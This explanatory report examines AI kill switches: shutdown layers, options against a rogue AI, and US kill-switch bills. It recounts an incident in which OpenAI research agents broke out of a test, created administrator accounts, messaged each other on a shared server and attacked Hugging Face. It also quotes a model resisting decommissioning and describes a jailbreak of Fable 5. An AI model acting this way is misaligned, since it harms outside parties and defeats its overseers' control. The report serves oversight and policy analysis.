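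In practice, imitation is also hard to distinguish from instrumental reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues quote a misbehaving model that wrote, before it acted, that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve its main goal. This is the coffee argument almost word for word, but the argument also appears in the novels and research papers that models learn from, so the model could be working it out or repeating it. Better training text may fix the behavior if the model is repeating the argument, but a model that works it out from its own goals would have the same reason to resist even if it had never been trained on a story about a computer.

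## What would it take to switch off a real AI system?

A system that never resists can still be hard to switch off. A company can usually stop an AI system on its own computers within hours, once it knows what to stop, but nobody has a reliable way to stop one that has spread across other people's computers around the world. Noticing the problem can also take longer than dealing with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI began shutting them down six days after the break-in ended.

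*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sorts the possible switches into levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks it acts through. At each level, someone has the technical control needed for a shutdown, but it may not be the company that built the model.

### From one agent to a whole building

The smallest switch stops one agent. Whoever runs the agent can normally end the program in seconds, which stops little besides the agent's current task. But in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that ending the program may not be enough, Gulf News reports. An emergency control may also have to cut the agent off from the network and from the servers that run its model.

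A business can also leave the agent running and take away its access. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the employee who launched it, with permissions only for its task. An administrator can then cancel the agent's permissions while the employee carries on working. If the agent were using the employee's login, cancelling that login would lock them both out.

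Many businesses may not be ready to do either. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells data security, so it has a reason to publicise such a gap.

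To stop a model everywhere on its servers, the company that runs it can refuse users' requests, cut the connections between servers or freeze their computing power. With preparation, its engineers might block users' requests within minutes, but every product that relies on the model would stop working too. The company may also be running the model in training and internal tests, which would continue after it closed the public service.

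Cutting the power to a data centre doesn't require understanding the software, and Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considers it easy. The operator has to disconnect the backup supply as well as the mains, which also cuts power to everything else in the building. At a cloud company's data centre, that could take down the websites and records of customers who have nothing to do with the AI. Cutting the power might not even stop the model, because chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out.

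### Replacing the model

Stopping a model may not stop the agents that use it, because an agent's harness, the software that runs it, can switch to another company's model. Switching requires an account with the second company and a few lines of code to redirect the request. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that he could replace OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, then with one from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally with a Chinese one.

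Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, made this kind of substitution while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they ran on their own servers. They used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

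People made that switch, but a harness could make it automatically. The case also shows that a replacement model may refuse the work. A supplier can also close the account that the harness uses. If only one supplier cuts off a rogue agent, the agent may be delayed only briefly. If all the main suppliers cut it off together, it would have to find an independently run model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

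GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model: its developer has published the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without any connection to the developer. The developer can take down its own download page, but this affects only people who don't yet have a copy. It can't command existing copies to stop, and it can't know how many there are, because people can pass them on. NDTV Profit reports that open-source models, and systems on outside hardware, may be beyond the original developer's control.

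A cloud company could refuse to run a published model, and police could seize a particular computer, but either measure would remove only the copies that somebody has found. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction. She says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that emergency shutdowns at different layers could deal with some problems but not all.

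Publishing weights also gives users a model that no supplier can block, a benefit that a recall would remove. Hugging Face could finish its investigation because it had such a model, and it advises other companies to have one ready before they are attacked. An attacker with the same model would be just as hard to cut off.

### From one building to the whole world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It sets aside local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and looks at three options that might have a global effect.

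One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, creating sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the small components attached to it. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it to about a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer expects large computing facilities to provide their own shielding.

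The pulse is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for the start of a nuclear war. If the AI survived on shielded machines or came back from backups, people would have to fight it without the electricity and communications the explosions had destroyed.

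Another option is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to disrupt the system that routes data between its many networks, or the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. They could also disconnect cables and other equipment. Vermeer thinks any of these would be very difficult and would probably leave parts of the internet working, because data can take so many alternative routes. A shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but a copy that already had a computer and electricity could keep running. People would also lose essential services, much as they do in *Transcendence*.

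The last option is to send another AI to hunt down the first. This could do less damage to everything else, but the idea is speculative, and people might lose control of the second AI too. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is most important. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Vermeer calls a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do", but thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents up to then.

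### The cost of switching off

Even a much smaller shutdown can cost a company enough to make it hesitate. Vermeer told USA Today that a company that turns off a data centre risks legal claims and angry customers, because the shutdown stops all the work in the building along with the rogue agent. If the company would not be liable for the harm caused by leaving the agent running, it might never be rational to use the switch, even if the switch works perfectly.

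Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that suddenly losing an AI model could disrupt a business's work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. They recommend that businesses list the processes that use AI, find out which supplier each one depends on, and prepare an alternative. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but their advice is sensible even for businesses that don't buy them.

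A backup supplier that keeps a shop's customer service running when one model goes down could also keep a misbehaving agent running after its model is shut off. Businesses can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which tasks may move to another model, and by requiring a person to approve the move for any agent that can spend money or change records.

Fierce Network's opinion piece *Where is your AI off switch now?* argues that an AI running essential infrastructure would not need to threaten anyone with missiles, as Colossus does, because people would depend on it too much to turn it off. That would be true of an electricity grid that nobody could run by hand, but the grid's owners could avoid such dependence by keeping the manual controls and training staff to use them, just as Hogan's planners give Janus a separate power plant for its air supply.

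### Eleven days in July

Conditions were fairly good for OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests in the company's own research environment, and OpenAI could stop the tests at any time. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so no customers depended on it. The dates and times (UTC) in the table come from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

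| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of a shared server and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt server, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were involved |
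| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible for the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work using that family of models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family still running and shuts it down |

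After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to start stopping the tests. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days. During those last hours, they continued to gain access to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had a working switch and could have acted much earlier, but the people able to use it decided they didn't need to. Staff had correctly traced the alert of 27 June to a cybersecurity test, where agents are supposed to look for weaknesses in software, so suspicious activity may have seemed normal. They also saw that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand how important this was.

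Hugging Face protected itself without knowing where the agents came from. It fixed the weakness they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen login details. These steps kept the agents out of its systems but could not stop them from running at OpenAI.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server itself. Until the companies compared their evidence, OpenAI knew that the agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked Hugging Face, which did not know where the attack had come from.

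OpenAI took longer to find everything it needed to stop than to start the shutdown. Its teams reported that the whole model family was shut down, but the last version turned up six days later, on 29 July. Burgess makes a similar mistake with his program in *The Adolescence of P-1*, although OpenAI kept looking. The company moved the model's saved versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

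The responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model had already used leftovers from the earlier attack to regain control of the shared server. If OpenAI had shut down only the first model, it would have missed those agents.

The independent evidence covers only part of this story. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concentrated on 7–13 July, the only week OpenAI asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A summary by Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved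 that week at about 1,200. The account of the missed alert in June and the shutdown in late July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though much of it is embarrassing enough that the company had little reason to invent it.

### What preparation can change

The incident is also a good argument for having a kill switch. OpenAI knew which computers the tests were running on and had the authority to stop them. If it had kept the tests switched off after finding the compromised server on 5 July, those agents could not have attacked Hugging Face the following weekend. A pause would have delayed some research, but that would have done much less harm than a break-in at another company.

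OpenAI says it is building tools to find and stop tests across the whole company, by type of agent or type of test, which should shorten the search for copies. It is also working on a system that will end a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert within a short time. That would help when nobody is watching, but it would not have ended the test on 27 June, because staff answered the alert and let the test continue.

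For cases like that, OpenAI plans to specify which behaviour staff must report to more senior people and who may order a pause. This could help if the rules are strict enough to apply even when there is a reassuring explanation. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for.

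Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that data-centre chips could have a switch built in. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message every minute or so. In *WarGames*, by contrast, the missile silos would launch if they stopped receiving signals.

Such a switch could stop a model even if its operator refused to cooperate, but anyone who blocked the messages could shut down many computers at once. The Indian Express reports similar concerns about hackers taking over kill switches, and says that redesigning chips could take years. Chips already in use would presumably lack the switch, so an operator could avoid it by continuing to use them.

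Other preparations need no new hardware. Feldgoise and colleagues list what people have to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. A company can't know the source of an incident in advance, but it can keep an up-to-date list of its systems and who controls them, and practise stopping one and looking for copies that are still running.

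### The fictional switch and the real one

Stories often put the machine in one place, and this is roughly true of some real systems. A research model that has never left its company's servers is more like HAL, which can be shut down from one compartment, than the Entity in *Mission: Impossible*, which spreads across networks. This is so even if the servers fill several buildings. The comparison with HAL no longer holds once the company publishes the weights, because other people can then run their own copies.

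Treating the threat as one machine is less realistic. The July attack involved about 1,200 agents, and those that broke into Hugging Face ran on two different models. There was also no single moment when everything could have been shut down. OpenAI had opportunities to stop the tests from 27 June, before anyone outside the company had been harmed, and was still finding things to switch off more than a month later. A film would probably start with the attack and leave out the alert that staff had investigated two weeks earlier.

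Bowman can run the ship without HAL, so he loses little he still needs by disconnecting it. OpenAI was in a similar position in July because its products didn't use the research model. The decision would have been harder if millions of customers had been using the model. *WarGames* comes closer to that situation because McKittrick has to consider what other machines will do when he turns one off.

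## Who has the power to order a real shutdown?

In the United States, the company that runs an AI model decides whether to switch it off. Members of Congress proposed several laws in 2026 on when the government may order a shutdown, but as of late November, Congress had never passed one. In June, however, the government got a leading model withdrawn worldwide by sending a letter about exports.

In fiction the order usually comes from a president or a general. The President in *Colossus* has the line between the two computers cut, and the commanding general in *WarGames* demands that his staff unplug WOPR. In both cases the government owns the machines and employs the people who receive the order. A real president who wanted to stop a commercial chatbot would need a law that allowed him to give orders to the private company running it. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone,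 Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, when, and on what.

### Fable 5 and the export letter

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that do defensive security work.

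Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the effect "a global kill switch" and says Anthropic used it within hours.

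The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In his view, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the weaknesses were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it tested eight other models and all of them could write the exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5.

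Those tests are Anthropic's own, and it had a lot to gain from the result. If they are right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. But in under three weeks Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, so the government's request for a fix was at least feasible. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

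The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This was a withdrawal in the sense used earlier, and easy to reverse, because nobody had deleted the weights or stopped the company's other models.

The order's legality is less clear. Commerce used a rule that lets it require, without public notice, that a single company get a licence for a particular export. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), no government had previously used export law to control who may use an AI system.

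Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty of treating access to Fable as an export. American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Fable's users type questions and read answers but never see the weights. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could ask millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. However, the same rules exempt software in the form that computers run, even though an expert could, with much work, recover the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make the software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying Fable should make a conversation with it one.

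Rozenshtein thinks Commerce's legal argument is at least plausible on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote use of American technology, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover such use. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

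Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Press coverage linked the bill to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted two days earlier. But the text on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The drafters therefore did not have the attack in mind, which helps to explain why the bill fits it badly.

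The Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to others as a service and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year. It would probably need to, because as computing gets cheaper, a model as powerful as today's could take less than $100 million of computing power to develop.

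Each company would have to keep the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from answering
- cut off all its users
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Under the bill, DHS would also have to consider including milder steps in its rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to an earlier version. A company that learned of a "covered incident" would have 15 days to report it to DHS.

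Under the bill, four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside testing. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down. The second is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The third is a system hiding its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it. The fourth is a loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. For example, a model that obtained its own weights without permission would qualify even if it had harmed nobody.

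The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that a covered incident has happened. The response would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company would also have to preserve the weights, tell users and confirm that it had obeyed, and DHS would then check its compliance. Keeping the weights would make a mistaken order reversible and give investigators something to examine, but the dangerous system would still exist.

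The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because DHS can give an order only after an incident has happened. A convincing forecast of harm wouldn't be enough, but catching a system resisting shutdown or deceiving its monitors could count as an incident even if no one had been hurt.

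The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary didn't respond within five days.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for breaking other parts of the Act. For the smallest company that meets the revenue test, $20 million is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep about 85% of its revenue. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a large company would find a court order harder to ignore than the fine.

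### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The answer depends mostly on the bill's exclusion for testing. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. There is a good reason to exclude this, because testers may want to see whether a model will sabotage its own shutdown, and companies would have a reason to stop looking if each case they found counted as a covered incident.

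The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". A lawyer for the government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, and certainly once they were inside another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the test was still running, with the same instructions and scoring, whatever the agents were doing.

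It is also unclear whether the bill would cover both models involved in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill is aimed at systems offered to other people, while OpenAI hadn't released one of the models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the other was a version of GPT, the family that OpenAI sells. OpenAI would almost certainly meet the revenue test. It is debatable whether the bill would also cover the unreleased model, since the text applies the $100 million test to a system and the revenue test to a company.

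If a court rejected the testing defence, the incident would appear to count as a loss of control as the bill defines it, even though nobody died and there is no public sign of $100 million in damage. The agents had created administrator accounts and taken over a server without permission.

Even then the Act wouldn't have prevented the attack. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over a server, a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If it had started when OpenAI realised its agents were probably responsible, the report would have been due on 4 August, more than two weeks after the company began shutting things down.

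The drafters could close most of this gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone outside it. They could also shorten the 15-day reporting deadline, since OpenAI began its shutdown less than 15 days after the agents returned to the internet.

### The rival bills

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch and would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study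 the subject first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. The objection blocked only the fast procedure, so the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

Kennedy's bill would keep the government out of the decision to order a shutdown, which would protect companies from political interference but leave the decision with people who may be reluctant to make it. When OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June, the company already had what the bill would require, and they let the test run.

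California had come closer to such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train, including any copies under their control. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by cost and size and ignored how people used them. The same criticism applies to the $100 million test in Lieu's bill, although DHS could revise that test every year.

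The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than Lieu's bill in one respect. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would cover research inside a company, where the Hugging Face attack began, and the government could use it before any harm occurred. But the government would have to show that the risk was catastrophic, which would be difficult with a break-in at one company. The Act would also set up a system of independent organisations to review companies' safety practices. Their reviews might catch problems that an emergency order would come too late to prevent.

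| Proposal | Who decides on a shutdown | When it could happen | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | The developer, which must be able to carry it out | Whenever the developer chooses | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | By order, after a covered incident | In a House committee in November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Whenever the company chooses | Blocked from fast passage in September 2026 |
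| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee in November 2026 |

Two other proposals deal with matters that come before a shutdown. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill that would have a federal standards agency work out how organisations should keep track of AI agents and check who built them. Like the people of *Erewhon*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would rather forbid the machine than rely on stopping it. The bill they announced would permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities or could overpower people.

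Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to the fourth-highest post in their leadership, wants his bill passed between the November elections and the end of this Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Akul Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. One obstacle is a disagreement over how far states can regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that moves towards Lieu's position.

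### Is a government switch worth the risk?

The Fable 5 order gives opponents of government switches their best evidence. Officials acted on disputed evidence, didn't explain the danger in their letter, and were already fighting the company in court. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A government that can switch off one company's product and leave its competitors alone can use that power to reward friends and punish critics.

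Anthropic draws a different lesson from the episode, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair, transparent process set out in law. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for compulsory testing by independent experts, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism.

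Lieu's bill has some of that protection. The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But all three officials work for the President, and a company's first appeal would go to the person who had just ruled against it. The public would also struggle to judge an order, because the bill would keep confidential any non-public information that companies give DHS under it.

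The bill also would not have replaced the export letter. Tricking a model into finding software flaws doesn't fit easily into any of the four kinds of covered incident, which all concern what the system does or causes, so DHS probably couldn't have used the Act to withdraw Fable. Nothing in the Act would stop Commerce from sending another letter. If Congress wants emergency shutdowns to follow fixed rules, it will have to limit Commerce's existing export power as well as create a new shutdown power.

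Paul's worry about the economy is partly about how far Kennedy's bill might reach. The revenue test in Lieu's bill would spare most makers of medical software, but an order against a large company's model would still disable any medical product that ran on it. The bill does direct DHS to consider the effect on critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The think tank CEPA argues that the Fable order hurt the people it was supposed to protect, because security teams lost a tool they were using to defend themselves.

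CEPA also says the order angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Anthropic's tests support part of this, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that could match Fable on the disputed task. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop powerful AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition. This objection is strong when the government wants to keep an ability out of foreign hands, but much weaker when it wants to stop a misbehaving system, because a Chinese company having a similar model is no reason to leave that system running.

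One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, replies in Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their own systems when something goes wrong. Moran says AI will and should keep advancing, and that the bill is meant to keep people able to control it. OpenAI's search in July for everything it had to stop was slow, which supports their argument to some extent. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, but it wouldn't explicitly require them to practise. DHS would have to add that requirement in its rules.

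### Government against laboratory

The Fable 5 dispute resembles the film of *Colossus* more than the novel, because in the film the leaders cut the line to protect their secrets and the scientists object. Commerce was likewise worried about what foreigners might get from Fable, and its makers thought the government was wrong. Neither government was reacting to a machine that had refused an order. Unlike in the film, Fable's makers could comply without anyone getting hurt, and they did so while publishing their objections.

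The other quarrel that year was closer to *The Machine*, in which the director of a military laboratory wants a weapon that obeys orders. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without restrictions. According to the editorial *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO shouldn’t be the only ones debating ethical use of AI*, that included using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without a human decision. Amodei refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the department's partnership with Anthropic and named the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious, and in June Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

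Within a few months, one department punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on its model, and another punished it for having too few. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the Pentagon objected to limits on its own use and Commerce to weak limits on what foreigners could do. Together they show a government that wants the technology for itself and control over who else gets it, much like the government in *A for Andromeda*. But Hegseth couldn't take over the project as the military does at Thorness, because Anthropic owned the model and had other customers. He could only stop buying it and try to discourage others from doing so.

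Anthropic doesn't fit the scientist's part very well either. It pays for its models, sells them and decides when to release them, so it is also the sponsor. Like Nathan in *Ex Machina*, it judges the safety of something it has a strong interest in keeping. It faces more outside scrutiny than he does, and government testers tried to break Fable's safeguards before the model was released. But Anthropic agreed to much of this scrutiny voluntarily.

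The sides changed again on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to develop new abilities more slowly. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could bankrupt them. In fiction, scientists sometimes ask for restraint and a confident president dismisses them, as in the novel *Colossus*, but it is much stranger for the technology's owners to ask.

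They could have started without him, as OpenAI had needed nobody's permission to stop its research model in July. But that model had no customers and had just taken part in a break-in. Stopping a profitable model that has done nothing wrong is much harder for a company acting alone, because its competitors can carry on and take its customers. If the companies all agree to slow down, each has to trust the others to keep their word, and any of them can start again whenever it likes. Fleming needs only an axe and a few minutes alone with the computer, but the head of an AI company who wanted the same result would have to persuade several rivals, at least one of them in China.

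## Do these stories change what the public expects?

Films give many people a ready-made picture of dangerous AI, but there is little evidence that they make the general public more afraid of it. Whether films affect what people believe about switching AI off is harder to tell, because researchers have mostly studied other questions.

These effects are easy to confuse. A person may think of the Terminator whenever someone mentions AI without being worried about it, and a very worried person may have no idea whether a company could shut down its own model. Beliefs about shutdown matter most for the kill-switch bills, because voters may see little reason to support a bill if they think such switches never work or that people can simply unplug any machine.

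### Do films make people afraid?

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using film images to scare the public. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority that both sides assumed they knew how Americans react to such images, but little research supported either side.

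Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked which well-known science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. In Carpenter's earlier polling, support for a campaign against the weapons also stayed the same whether or not the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the label. When people in the later experiment explained their answers in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave various moral and tactical reasons for not letting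 machines decide to kill.

With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to six percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the experiment would probably have missed a reminder's effect if it shifted opinion by only two or three points. Many people also opposed the weapons already, which left fewer for a frightening phrase to persuade. Still, if film images strongly influenced the public, this experiment should have detected it.

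People who had seen a lot of science fiction did react. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But whatever led them to watch science fiction may also have shaped their view of the weapons, so the films may not have caused their opposition. A keen viewer may read more about technology, for example, and have learned about the weapons that way. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was highest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who presumably had better sources of information than films.

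The reminder is stronger evidence than the viewing habits, because the researchers decided who got it. It suggests that fans connect the films with real weapons when reminded of the films. It doesn't show that these fans would have supported the weapons if they had never seen a robot film.

People's expectations of AI could also affect how realistic they find films about it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Those who thought that films and other entertainment show AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as "apocalyptic robots" or possible emotional partners than as a threat to jobs or a tool for surveillance. Films may have given them these expectations, but people who already expected a robot apocalypse would also be more likely to find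 *Terminator 2* realistic.

Questioning the same people twice can reduce this problem. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the study. Respondents answered three questions about whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

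How often people watched science fiction in March did not predict how their opinion of AI had changed by the autumn. It made a difference only in combination with other habits, and in opposite directions. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more favourable to AI than people who didn't watch it, with predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.30. Among the fans, those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were less favourable than those who never did, scoring 1.77 against 2.65.

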